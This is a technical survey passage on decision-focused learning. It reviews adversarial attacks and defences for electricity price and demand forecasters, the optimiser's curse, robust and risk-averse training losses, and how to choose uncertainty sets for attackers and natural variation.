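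The fourth step matters because a forecaster can learn to avoid old attacks without becoming safer. Suppose two weather stations report the same temperature, and the forecaster gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A gradient attack alters only the first station's reading. If a designer stores these altered examples and retrains on them, the forecaster can move all its weight to the second station. The stored attacks then no longer affect it, but a new attack on the second station shifts the forecast by the same ε as before. Searching for new attacks after each update prevents this. Dividing the weight differently does not help, as with the ten thermometers, so the forecaster has to reduce the total weight, which makes it respond less to real changes in temperature.

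To protect decisions instead of predictions, the designer can use the realised cost in steps 2 and 3. With ten attack steps, each example then requires solving the optimisation problem about eleven times instead of once. At that rate, a pass over the data for the 118-bus grid, which took ten minutes with specialised software, would take nearly two hours. Wan and Liu propose a surrogate loss that requires no optimisation during training, and report decisions competitive with those of leading methods in a small fraction of the training time. Their loss could presumably speed up decision-focused attacks too.

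In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) build the worst-case feature perturbation into the loss. They derive a convex surrogate for this loss that is efficient to minimise, and report better decisions on new data and more stable training than with the standard decision-focused method.

### Farhat's benchmark

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) was the first paper to compare decision-focused methods under both kinds of attack. It tested ten such methods and a "two-stage" baseline trained on squared error. Farhat attacked each one with the one-step gradient sign method at sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15, and averaged the results over ten trials. None of the forecasters had adversarial training.

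There were three problems, each in two versions:

- **Shortest path.** A neural network predicts the cost of crossing each square of a map from the computer game Warcraft, and the optimiser finds the cheapest route between opposite corners.
- **Portfolio.** A linear model predicts asset returns from synthetic features, and the optimiser picks investments subject to a limit on risk.
- **Knapsack.** A linear model predicts the value of each half-hour of a day from eight features, using data from the Irish electricity market. The optimiser selects the most valuable set of half-hours whose weights fit within a capacity of 60 or 120, out of a total weight of 240.

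On the portfolio problem, the decisions barely changed under either attack. The attacks were fairly mild there, since the features come from a standard normal distribution and the largest change to them was 15% of a standard deviation. The attacks also had little effect on the shortest-path forecasters.

In the knapsack problem, by contrast, methods with low regret before the attack lost the least decision quality when the attack targeted prediction error, and methods with high initial regret lost the most. When the attack targeted regret, the order reversed. Smart Predict Then Optimize, for example, did well against attacks on prediction error and poorly against attacks on regret at both knapsack capacities. Two exceptions, one that differentiates black-box solvers and one based on implicit maximum likelihood estimation, were among the most robust to both attacks at both capacities.

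Farhat's explanation is that a method with low regret has learned which predictions matter for the decision, so an attack that only increases prediction error tends not to harm the decision. The same knowledge helps an attacker who targets the decision, because the attacker can use the gradients to locate the good solution and move away from it. The gradients of a method that never found good solutions are less useful to the attacker. Farhat hypothesises more broadly that decisions are most robust when a forecaster both finds the best decision and predicts values close to the true ones. All the knapsack forecasters had large prediction errors, whereas errors were small on the portfolio problem and mostly small on the shortest-path problem.

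This fits the results but does not establish the cause. Farhat computed each decision attack with the smoothed substitute used to train that method, so the strength of the attack varied along with the forecaster. A method could look robust because its substitute gave the attack poor directions. The two-stage baseline has no substitute, so Farhat tested it only against prediction attacks, although a decision attack could have used another method's substitute. The baseline's place among the most robust methods at capacity 120 therefore rests on prediction attacks alone. The ranking also measures the change from each method's own starting point, and a forecaster that already makes poor decisions has less room to get worse.

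Decision-focused methods may also resist prediction attacks because their training does not always keep predictions on the right scale, since doubling every predicted value leaves the best selection unchanged. Suppose that all 48 predictions are too high and that the same eight weights produce each of them. The prediction attack then raises every prediction by ε‖w‖₁, which preserves the differences between half-hours and usually changes the selection little. A decision attack raises some predictions and lowers others, so it can close a gap of up to 2ε‖w‖₁ between two predictions. This would not explain the resilience of the two-stage baseline, whose predictions should be too high for some half-hours and too low for others.

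### Attacks on electricity prices

Kortmann and Cramer found a similar reversal in 2026 when they varied the attack but kept the forecaster the same. They studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicted the next day's hourly prices in Germany from forecasts of demand, wind and solar generation and from the previous day's prices. The attacker could see the whole network and alter its inputs.

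One attack simply pushed the predicted prices as far as possible from their original values. The other aimed for a mirror image of the day's price profile:

target price = μ − 3(p̂ − μ)

where p̂ is the original forecast for an hour and μ is the day's average. If the forecast is 40 in one hour and 80 in another, with an average of 60, the targets are 120 and 0, so the cheap hour looks expensive and the expensive hour looks free. The attack needs no gradient through the optimiser because the target already reflects what the schedule is sensitive to.

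The plain attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but much less financial damage. It tended to move all the day's prices up or down together. In the basic version of the factory model, total consumption over the day is fixed, so adding the same amount to every hourly price adds the same sum to the cost of every schedule and doesn't change which schedule is cheapest.

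The table shows the effect of the mirror attack on four industrial processes in November 2024. An attack size of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the input data. Kortmann and Cramer judged that people could easily spot attacks larger than 0.1.

| Electrolysis process | Saving from flexible scheduling | Loss at attack size 0.1 | Loss at attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
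| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

Flexible scheduling thus kept more than 90% of its benefit under attacks small enough to escape notice. In a separate test on an illustrative process, the largest attack removed practically all of the benefit in winter but left some in the summer months, when solar power gives prices a strong daily shape that is hard to invert.

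These losses are probably not the worst possible, because the mirror is a rule of thumb and an attacker who used the gradient of the actual schedule might cause larger ones. But Kortmann and Cramer assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network, which outsiders seldom have.

### Attacks on electricity demand

Many demand forecasters rely on weather data from outside services, so an attacker can alter their inputs without breaching the grid operator's own network. In the 2019 experiments of *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, altered temperatures raised operating costs and could also lead to load shedding and infeasible generator schedules. The weather forecast itself may also be open to attack, and *FABLE* (2025) develops attacks on AI weather models. It notes that earlier attacks on energy forecasts mostly ignored the spatial structure of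 weather. An altered temperature that doesn't fit the readings at any neighbouring station should be easier to spot.

Chao and colleagues studied the period after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and use demand forecasts to decide the order. Their attack computes the gradient for every weather entry from the previous 72 hours, then alters only the entries with the largest gradients. They used the attacked forecasts to plan restoration of a 123-bus test network, which splits into four islands during the process, and checked the plans against actual demand. One island withstood the attack, but in another, altering four entries made the second stage infeasible and left 81% of demand without power.

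The error behind that failure was only 0.8%. The plan for the stage assumed a load of 2,822 kW, and the actual load was 2,844 kW. The generators that had to make up the difference could not increase their output fast enough. In the first stage, the same island had absorbed a 21 kW error because those generators did not yet have a ramping limit.

Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate when nobody attacks it. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than 0.8%, so a plan with so little margin would probably fail sometimes even without an attacker. Making the forecaster less sensitive to altered weather data would not prevent those failures. The paper recommends keeping more generation in reserve and using robust planning, and does not test adversarial training.

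Other attacks alter past consumption readings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields. The table shows the increase in error for four of them, divided by the error without an attack, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. The gradient attack used 300 steps of projected gradient descent, and the query attack used only the forecaster's outputs.

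| Forecaster | Electricity, gradient attack | Electricity, query attack | Solar, gradient attack | Solar, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |

The most recent readings were the most vulnerable. A longer history made the forecasters more accurate on clean data but gave the attacker more readings to alter. With half the readings open to attack, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under a gradient attack more than sevenfold. These figures are averages over several limits on the size of the changes, some of which allowed large changes to every reading.

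### What adversarial training gains and loses

There is less evidence on adversarial training for energy forecasts than on attacks. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) reports that adversarial training made a wind forecaster significantly more robust. Kortmann and Cramer, reviewing this work and a similar study of solar forecasts, note that in both cases the forecasts became more robust but less accurate. In *QSTAformer* (2025), adversarial training lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points, and accuracy stayed at 95% or above, but the model classifies whether a grid's voltage is stable and does not forecast a quantity.

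Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, tested adversarial training on forecasters of several kinds of data, including one customer's electricity consumption over the next 12 hours. They required the attack to stay below the threshold of an alarm that monitors the data, instead of limiting the size of the perturbation. They trained a forecaster on clean data, generated attacks against it, then continued training on the attacked inputs with the true outcomes as targets. This reduced the average error under attack by up to 10%. The gain looks much smaller than for the image classifiers, but the results are not strictly comparable, because an alarm threshold can allow much larger changes than a limit on each pixel.

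Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, argue that adversarial training is resource-intensive for large pretrained forecasters and can fit the known attacks too closely. They leave the forecaster unchanged and screen its inputs. If the detector flags a series of meter readings, a repair program filters out suspicious fluctuations, using a similar period from the same customer's history as a guide. The best detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was above 0.91 on all three datasets and both attacks. Repair reduced the attacks' distortion of the forecasts by 39% to 89% for one forecaster and 9% to 45% for another.

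Repair worked less well during rare events such as heatwaves, when an operator most needs a good forecast. The program classified only 55% of flagged readings as fit for repair, compared with 94% in normal conditions. Nearly 10% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse, compared with 2% normally.

### Attackers who adapt

The case for repeating the attack throughout training assumes that a real attacker will respond to the finished forecaster. Anand and Pappas describe this as a game in which the designer commits to a forecaster first and the attacker then picks the most harmful reply. Training against a fixed collection of attacks instead assumes that the attacker moves first.

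A fixed test can make a forecaster look safer than it is. Under the gradient attack, TimeMoE looks like one of the safest forecasters in the table, but the query attack does about twice as much damage to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its design, which sends different inputs to different parts of the network, disrupts the gradient. An attacker who noticed this would switch methods. Anand and Pappas likewise found that attacks made without access to the forecaster caused at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with a small step size. Projected gradient descent is a weak attack in that setting, so the result is better evidence that weak tests mislead than that attacks without gradients are superior.

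Attackers can also adapt by targeting the cost of the decision instead of the prediction error. A forecaster trained against attacks on prediction error may be protected mainly against errors that leave the decision unchanged, like the uniform price shifts in Kortmann and Cramer's experiment. This hardly matters for a single linear forecast, because both attacks can shift it by at most ε‖w‖₁, so smaller weights limit both. But when the forecast is 24 hourly prices, the cost depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size, so the attack used in training should target the cost.

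Keeping a forecaster secret offers some protection, but perhaps not for long. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct a forecaster by submitting features and observing the resulting decisions. The paper's defence slightly alters decisions near the points where the best choice changes. Its guarantee covers attackers who treat the altered decisions as unaltered, and the paper leaves attackers who model the defence to future work. The screening system of Shi and colleagues has a similar gap. They assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, yet the two attacks in their main tests were existing methods not designed to evade it.

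*Learning to Attack* (2026) describes an attacker that adapts to its targets' defences. The targets were contextual bandits, programs that repeatedly choose an option based on features and learn from the reward. Against more robust bandits, the attacker switched from brute force to stealthier, carefully timed changes. Those bandits still accumulated less regret, so their defences helped even though the attacker adapted.

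Whether a forecaster needs this protection depends on how much damage an attack would do. For Kortmann and Cramer's four processes, the mirror attack at size 0.1 added between 0.2% and 0.6% to the electricity bill. If adversarial training itself raised the bill by more than that, it would lose money even if an attack came every day and the training blocked it completely. If attacks came on one day in a hundred, protection would be worth at most about 0.006% of the bill to the factories. A grid operator restoring power after a blackout could justify paying far more, because a few altered temperatures might leave most of an island without electricity.

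## Irreducible variation in predicted parameters and training that allows for it

Prices, travel times and demand differ from their forecasts even when nobody has tampered with the features. For one common kind of problem, this scatter does not change the best decision.

### When the average is enough

Let z list how much a planner uses of each option, and let y list what each option costs per unit, so that the total cost is yᵀz. The planner fixes z before y is known, so z can move outside the average:

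E(yᵀz | x) = E(y | x)ᵀz

The right-hand side contains only the average of y for the given features, called the conditional mean. Two cost distributions with the same mean therefore have the same best decision, however much their spreads differ. Schutte and colleagues conclude that for such problems a forecaster can predict a single number per parameter without loss, provided the number is the conditional mean.

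Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) give an example with two routes in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B usually takes 20 minutes, but one time in ten it takes 60, for instance because of a railway crossing. Route B averages 24 minutes, so a driver who wants the lowest average travel time should take it, just as if it took 24 minutes every day. A driver who adds a ten-minute safety margin to route B switches to route A and travels six minutes longer a day on average.

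This argument assumes a linear cost, known constraints, a planner who cares only about the average, and a known conditional mean. The scatter can matter when any of these assumptions fails.

The spread of y can be irrelevant to the best decision even when the cost is nonlinear. If the cost of decision z is (z − y)², its average is (z − μ)² + τ², where μ is the mean of y and τ² its variance, so the best decision is still the mean. The spread matters when the change in cost from a small increase in z is not linear in y. With the lopsided penalties for electricity, that change jumps once demand exceeds the schedule, so the best schedule was 111.7 units for an average demand of 100.

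Uncertain constraints have a similar effect even if the objective is linear. Suppose a ferry can carry 400 tonnes and earns 100 per lorry, and lorries weigh 40 tonnes on average with a standard deviation of 5. A planner who uses the average books ten lorries. About half the time their total weight exceeds the limit, and the planner has to leave one behind, losing the fare and paying 300 in compensation. Expected earnings are about 800, compared with almost 900 for nine lorries.

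*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) handles such problems with a correction rule, which turns a plan into one that is feasible under the true parameters. Regret then compares the corrected plan with the best one:

regret = C(corr(z, y), y) − C(z(y), y)

The correction on the ferry is to leave a lorry behind, just as the correction on the power grid is redispatch. Decision-focused methods seldom account for uncertain constraints, according to *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty* (2025).

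Estimation error is a subtler exception. With a linear cost, a planner who cares only about the average needs just one number per parameter, averaged over all the plausible forecasters as well as over the scatter. In principle, this planner need not hedge against estimation error either. But the number has to be calculated to account for estimation error, and an ordinary estimate is not.

### The optimiser's curse

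Suppose a firm has to choose among ten suppliers. It knows from long experience that one of them costs 98 on average. The other nine each cost 100 on average, but the firm has only a few noisy records for each, so its estimates have a standard deviation of 5. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the lowest of the nine estimates averages 92.6, and there is a 98% chance that at least one is below 98. The firm therefore almost always passes over the cheapest supplier and pays about seven more than it expected.

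James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The option that looks best tends to be one whose error is favourable, so the result is worse than predicted on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. An attacker who makes a poor option look cheap does similar harm, but here nobody chose the errors. Unlike an attack, the curse weakens as ordinary data accumulate. With 25 times as many records, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the chance of passing over the cheapest supplier falls to 19%.

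Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. If the firm knows that suppliers' true averages typically lie within about 2 of 100, it should move each noisy estimate towards 100, keeping only 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of the difference. An estimate then has to be below 85.5 to beat the supplier that costs 98, which happens in fewer than 2% of cases. This method replaces the raw estimates with better ones, without adding a safety margin or considering a worst case.

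### How noise misleads training on regret

Noise causes a related problem while the forecaster is learning. The observed regret on a training example compares the forecaster's decision with the one that turned out best that day, and a decision can turn out best by luck. Schutte and colleagues show that this favours options with a high variance. In their example all options cost the same on average, but some hardly vary while others vary a lot, independently and symmetrically. A steady option can be best only if every volatile one turns out worse than average. With s steady and v volatile options, the chances are

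P(a given steady option is best) = (1/s) · (1/2)ᵛ

P(a given volatile option is best) = (1/v) · (1 − (1/2)ᵛ)

If one steady option and three volatile ones have the same average cost, the steady option is cheapest on 12.5% of days and each volatile one on 29%. The bias can also hide a real difference in average cost. If the steady option costs 98 and the volatile ones average 100, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10, the steady option is cheapest on only 19% of days despite its lower average cost.

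Unlimited data would remove the bias if training could minimise the average observed regret directly. But training has to rely on a substitute with useful gradients, and the substitute can keep the bias. A widely used one is SPO+, the loss behind the Smart Predict Then Optimize method. Its gradient with respect to the forecast is

2 ( z(y) − z(2ŷ − y) )

where z(·) has a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The first term is the decision that was best in hindsight.

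If route B in the earlier example takes 130 minutes on its bad days, it averages 31 minutes, so route A is better. If the forecaster starts by predicting 30 minutes for both routes, then on a normal day z(y) is B, while 2ŷ − y is 30 for A and 40 for B, which selects A. The gradient for B is 2, so training lowers the forecast for B. On a bad day the gradient is −2, and training raises the forecast by the same amount, although B is 100 minutes slower than A on a bad day and only ten minutes faster on a normal day. Training lowers the forecast nine times for every time it raises it, and settles on a forecast that makes route B five minutes faster than A. A forecaster trained on squared error would predict 31 minutes for B, which correctly favours A.

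SPO+ fails here because the delays are so lopsided. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas, who proposed it, proved that with unlimited data it leads to decisions that are best on average under certain conditions, including costs being distributed symmetrically around their mean.

Limited data add a different problem, which Schutte and colleagues illustrate with a coffee stand. Each day the owner turns a batch of chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate, depending on the temperature. If ice cream or hot chocolate was best on every recorded day, a forecast has zero regret as long as it ranks the best treat first on those days, however low its forecast for cookies. Training on regret can therefore leave the cookie forecast far too low, and the owner then makes the wrong treat on a mild day. Training on squared error would at least use the recorded cookie profits.

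### Three corrected losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that depend less on the single decision that was best in hindsight. The ordinary observed regret is yᵀ(z(ŷ) − z(y)).

The robust-optimisation loss replaces z(y) with a decision that would still be good if the observed costs were somewhat wrong:

L = yᵀ( z(ŷ) − z_RO(y) ), where z_RO(y) minimises max { y′ᵀz : y′ ∈ U(y) }

The uncertainty set U(y) lets each cost change by at most a fraction ρ and limits the sum of the absolute fractional changes to Γ. The experiments used ρ = 0.5 and Γ = n/8 for n costs, so in the worst case a quarter of the costs can rise by 50%.

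The top-k loss compares the forecaster's decision with the k best decisions under the observed costs instead of only the best one:

L = (1/k) Σⱼ yᵀ( z(ŷ) − z₍ⱼ₎(y) )

The nearest-neighbour loss uses other days. It finds the k training examples with the most similar features and mixes each one's costs with those of the current example:

L = (1/k) Σⱼ ỹⱼᵀ( z(ŷ) − z(ỹⱼ) ), where ỹⱼ = w·yⱼ + (1 − w)·y

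Setting w = 0 recovers the observed regret. The experiments use k = 10 and w = 0.5. If the neighbours' costs have the same distribution, the average of the ten mixed cost vectors then has about a third of the variance of a single observation. Mixing weakens the effect of luck but does not always remove it. In the example with the 130-minute delay, mixing lowers the share of comparisons in which route B looks best from 90% to just over 80%, and SPO+ still chooses B.

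The first two losses change only the benchmark, which does not depend on the forecast, so they do not change the gradient of the true regret. They work because the gradients of SPO+ and similar substitutes for the regret contain z(y), so replacing z(y) changes what the forecaster learns. The robust-optimisation loss therefore uses a worst case only during training, and the optimiser still treats the forecast as exact when it makes the real decision.

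Schutte and colleagues tested the losses on two problems, finding the shortest path across a 10 × 10 grid and planning a travelling salesperson's tour of 20 places. The table gives regret on new data as a percentage of the best achievable cost, and the last four columns use SPO+ as the training method. The noisy version multiplies every cost by a random factor between 0 and 2.

| Problem | Training examples | Noise | Squared error | Observed regret | Robust optimisation | Top-k | Nearest neighbour |
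|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 100 | None | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Shortest path | 100 | High | 67.0 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Shortest path | 1,000 | None | 13.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Shortest path | 1,000 | High | 53.2 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 46.1 | 44.3 |
| Salesperson | 100 | High | 45.5 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Salesperson | 1,000 | High | 41.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 23.7 |

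The nearest-neighbour loss did best overall. Its largest gain came with another training method, which adds random perturbations to the forecast: regret fell from 67.3% to 56.1% on the noisy shortest-path problem with 100 training examples. Across both routing problems and both methods, the corrected losses were significantly better in 24 of 36 comparisons with 100 training examples and never significantly worse. With 1,000 examples they were better in 13 and worse in four, three of them on the shortest-path problem without noise. On a third problem, scheduling machines around electricity prices, there were too few data to show much.

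Most of the regret in the noisy problems remains whichever loss is used, and much of it is probably unavoidable with a hindsight benchmark. However, the corrections add little computation because the optimiser can solve the extra problems before training starts. With ten neighbours and 100 passes over the data, it solves about 9% more problems in total.

### A decision rule that hedges

The corrected losses leave the decision itself exposed to estimation error. When two options are nearly tied, a small forecast error can move the whole decision from one to the other. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, change the decision rule and train the forecaster through the new rule. They start from a planner who prepares for any forecast error u of limited size:

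minimise over z: max { (ŷ + u)ᵀz : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ϑ } = ŷᵀz + ϑ‖z‖₂

The most harmful error points in the same direction as z, which produces the penalty on the right. Tan and colleagues then replace this penalty with a smoother one:

z_γ(ŷ) minimises ŷᵀz + (γ/2)‖z‖₂²

As the planner varies ϑ or γ, the two rules produce the same decisions, and a larger γ corresponds to a larger ϑ.

Suppose that a firm can divide an order between two suppliers with forecast costs of 100 and 98. The ordinary rule gives the whole order to the second supplier, and would give it all to the first if the second forecast rose to 102. The new rule gives the second supplier a share of

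1/2 + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)/(2γ)

limited to between 0 and 1. With γ = 10 the share is 60%, and it falls to 40% if the forecast rises to 102. The same 60% share would result from guarding against any error with a combined size of up to 7.2.

The decision changes continuously because the new rule picks the feasible point closest to −ŷ/γ. When the feasible set is convex, the closest point never moves further than the target does, so a change Δ in the forecast moves the decision by at most ‖Δ‖₂/γ, whether the change comes from noise or from a faulty feature. Continuity also provides gradients for training. But convexity rules out choices between indivisible options, such as whole lorries or a single route. A calibrated uncertainty set could distinguish the well-known supplier in the earlier example from the nine uncertain ones, but this rule treats all forecasts as equally unreliable unless the designer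 changes the penalty.

Tan and colleagues give several reasons to hedge, including limited data, a forecaster too simple for the true relation, and conditions that change after training. They add that the realised cost is random in any case, but their equation for the conditional mean shows that this randomness gives a planner who minimises a linear average cost no reason to hedge.

Their theory also implies that the hedge helps only while the forecaster is imperfect, and disappears when the forecaster is flexible and data are unlimited. If the suppliers' true averages are 100 and 98, the best decision is still to give the second supplier everything. Under the new rule with γ = 10, this requires a forecast gap of at least 10, so an ideally trained forecaster predicts a gap that large instead of the true gap of 2, and the hedge has no effect.

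Minimising the true loss under this rule is hard because the loss is not convex, so Tan and colleagues train on a convex upper bound, which they call RSPO+. With unlimited data and symmetric noise, a forecaster trained on RSPO+ predicts twice the conditional mean. Doubling the forecasts would not change the decision under the ordinary rule, but the decision under the new rule depends on the size of the gap between them. In the supplier example, the forecasts become 200 and 196, and the second supplier gets 70% of the order when γ = 10. The firm then loses 0.6 per unit on average, and more data would not reduce this loss.

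This failure occurs only when γ is above a threshold, which is 4 for the two suppliers. Tan and colleagues show how to compute the threshold with a linear program, and in their example it is 1.5. The threshold is lowest when options are nearly tied, but a wrong split then adds little loss. For two suppliers, the average loss from this failure cannot exceed γ/16 per unit.

A designer could instead train with SPO+ and add the hedge afterwards. However, SPO+ trains the forecaster for a decision rule that ignores the scale of its predictions. Forecasts of 100 and 98 lead to the same ordinary decision as forecasts of 50 and 49, but with γ = 10 the hedged rule gives the preferred option a 60% share in the first case and 55% in the second. Tuning γ can correct the overall scale but not a scale that varies with the features.

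Tan and colleagues compared both approaches, along with ordinary SPO+ and squared error, on simulated transport and portfolio problems, using linear forecasters and medians over 20 repetitions. In the transport problem with 100 links between suppliers and customers, RSPO+ made the best decisions with 80 to 140 training examples and roughly matched the best method with 160. Its lead was largest in networks with 200 or more links. With 50 links, or when the true relation was linear, it did about as well as SPO+ with or without the added hedge. RSPO+ forecasts were usually less accurate than those from either version of SPO+, so its advantage came from errors that did less harm to the decision.

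The noise experiment provides the most direct evidence on irreducible variation. RSPO+ had the lowest regret at every noise level, but its lead was largest when there was little noise. If hedging mainly protected against scatter in the outcomes, the lead should have grown with the noise. The results fit better with hedging that protects against the errors a linear forecaster makes when the true relation is curved. That cannot be the whole explanation, because RSPO+ also led on the portfolio problem when the true relation was linear. There, its lead over the hedge added after training became clearer with more data, which does not fit Tan and colleagues' summary that the gains are largest when samples are limited.

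They also improved the RSPO+ forecaster by following the gradient of the true loss, which the continuous rule makes possible. This lowered regret on new portfolio data at every sample size, and most with 40 or 60 examples.

Tan and colleagues' bound on the forecaster's excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, which they take as a reason to hedge more when data are scarce. But the bound measures the distance from the best forecaster under the same rule, and does not measure how good that rule is. If γ is very large and the forecasts are limited in size, the decision hardly depends on the forecast, so there is little to learn.

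### Training on the worst regrets

A planner may also want to avoid bad outcomes even if this makes the average outcome worse. One way to do this is to minimise conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The CVaR of travel time is 30 minutes on route A and 60 on the original route B, so a cautious driver takes A although B is faster on average.

Mandi and colleagues apply CVaR to regret instead of cost, which can reverse the choice of route. They replace route B with a tunnel route that takes 5 minutes on the one day in ten when the tunnel is open and 40 minutes otherwise. The table compares route A with each alternative.

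| Minutes | Route A against route B | Route B | Route A against tunnel | Tunnel route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 30 | 24 | 30 | 36.5 |
| Worst 10% of travel times | 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Average regret | 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Worst 10% of regrets | 10 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

Minimising the worst regrets selects the tunnel route, which is slower on average, in the worst case and on nine days in ten. Its only advantage is that the driver never misses the open tunnel. Mandi and colleagues defend the criterion with the example of investors, who may avoid risky assets altogether, and so miss large gains, if they look only at the worst returns. The criterion makes sense for a fund manager whose clients compare results with what the market offered. Mandi and colleagues also mention emergency vehicles, for which minimising the worst travel times seems better.

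Their method, RESTRO, keeps the ordinary decision rule and changes how much each training example counts. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and η is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch, the example's weight is

λᵢ = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β(ℓᵢ/η − 1) ) )

With β = 10, an example whose loss is 1.5 times the threshold gets a weight of 0.99, and one whose loss is half the threshold gets 0.007. With β = 0.1, all the weights are close to 0.5, and training is almost the same as without weighting. Multiplying each example's gradient by its weight adds very little computing time.

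The training data contain only one outcome for each set of features, so RESTRO cannot estimate the worst regrets for a particular kind of day and pools all the days instead. Suppose that one day in ten is a holiday with a regret of 20, while on other days the regret is 10 one time in ten and otherwise zero. Computing CVaR separately for the two kinds of day and averaging gives 11. The pooled CVaR is 20 and depends only on the holidays. Mandi and colleagues prove that the pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the separate CVaRs, so reducing the pooled CVaR also limits the average. But if the regret on holidays is irreducible, training concentrates on examples from which the model can learn nothing.

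A large observed regret can come from a bad forecast or from bad luck, and the weights are the same in either case. The nearest-neighbour loss reduces the influence of individual outcomes, whereas RESTRO increases the influence of the most extreme ones. In a batch of 32 examples, only about three are above the threshold, so a few unlucky days can dominate an update.

Mandi and colleagues tested RESTRO with SPO+ on standard data and on versions with long tails. In the long-tailed shortest-path data, certain links cost a tenth of their usual amount on 80% of days and three times as much on the other 20%. The table gives the average of the worst 10% of regrets on new data, in units that differ between problems.

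| Problem and data | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, long-tailed | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, long-tailed | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Energy scheduling, standard | 166,331 | 159,213 | 157,177 |
| Energy scheduling, long-tailed | 242,105 | 238,958 | 227,849 |

RESTRO makes little difference on the standard data. On the long-tailed routing and knapsack data it cuts the worst regrets by more than half compared with SPO+, but squared error already achieves most of that reduction. On the shortest-path problem the gap between squared error and RESTRO is smaller than the variation between repetitions. SPO+ probably does badly there because, as in the example with the 130-minute delay, its gradient depends more on how often the special links are best than on how much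 they cost on bad days. The special links have lower costs on average, so avoiding them should raise costs on ordinary days, but the comparisons report only the worst regrets and do not show by how much.

Another approach is to forecast the whole distribution of the parameters. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to produce possible outcomes for the given features, then chooses the decision with the lowest CVaR across those outcomes. This estimates the risk separately for each set of features, but each decision requires solving a larger optimisation problem that covers many outcomes. In tests on the worst outcomes, models trained with more weight on bad outcomes did better than models trained on the average.

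However, most of the reported gains come from tests of average regret. On a portfolio problem, Wang and colleagues report a regret of 3.7%, compared with 6.9% for SPO+ and 16.9% for squared error. They attribute the improvement to knowing the full distribution. But the objective in that problem is linear in the uncertain returns, and its quadratic risk term uses a fixed covariance matrix, so finding the decision with the best average outcome requires only the conditional mean of the returns. The gain probably comes from a more flexible model that estimates the mean better.

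## Choosing the uncertainty set for an attacker and for natural variation

Worst-case training and worst-case planning both need an uncertainty set, which bounds the disturbance. The protection may fail against any possible disturbance that the set omits. If the set includes many disturbances that cannot happen, the planner gives up performance to guard against them. Records of ordinary days show how much demand and costs naturally vary, but the designer has to work out what an attacker could do.

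### What an attacker can change

Security engineers call a description of the attacker's abilities a threat model. For a forecaster's features, it has to specify which features the attacker can reach, how far each one can move, what the changes cost the attacker and which changes would set off an alarm. In symbols, the uncertainty set is

Δ(x) = { δ : |δⱼ| ≤ uⱼ for features within reach, δⱼ = 0 for the rest, cost(δ) ≤ B, no alarm at x + δ }

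where uⱼ is the largest possible change to feature j and B is the attacker's budget. The set depends on x because a reading of 25 degrees is suspicious in January but not in July.

For example, a linear forecaster might add 2 MW of demand for each degree at each of five weather stations, add 0.8 MW for each MW of the previous day's demand, and subtract 30 MW at weekends. If an attacker has broken into the service that supplies readings from two of the stations, and the operator's checks catch any change of more than 3 degrees, the attacker can shift the forecast by up to 2 MW per degree × 2 stations × 3 degrees = 12 MW without being caught. The attacker can't exploit the other features, because the previous day's demand comes from the operator's own meters and anybody can check the weekend marker against a calendar.

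The budget matters when the attacker can't afford to break into every service. If each break-in costs the same and the attacker can pay for k of them, the worst case is an attack on the k services with the largest sums of |wⱼ|uⱼ over their features. A designer can therefore reduce the damage by buying weather data from several independent suppliers.

Alarms are harder to turn into a limit. Suppose that an alarm compares all the readings with a trusted backup and measures the differences by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary errors. If the alarm goes off above t, and the attacker can replace the ordinary errors with chosen ones, the largest undetected shift in a linear forecast is

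√t · √(wᵀΣw)

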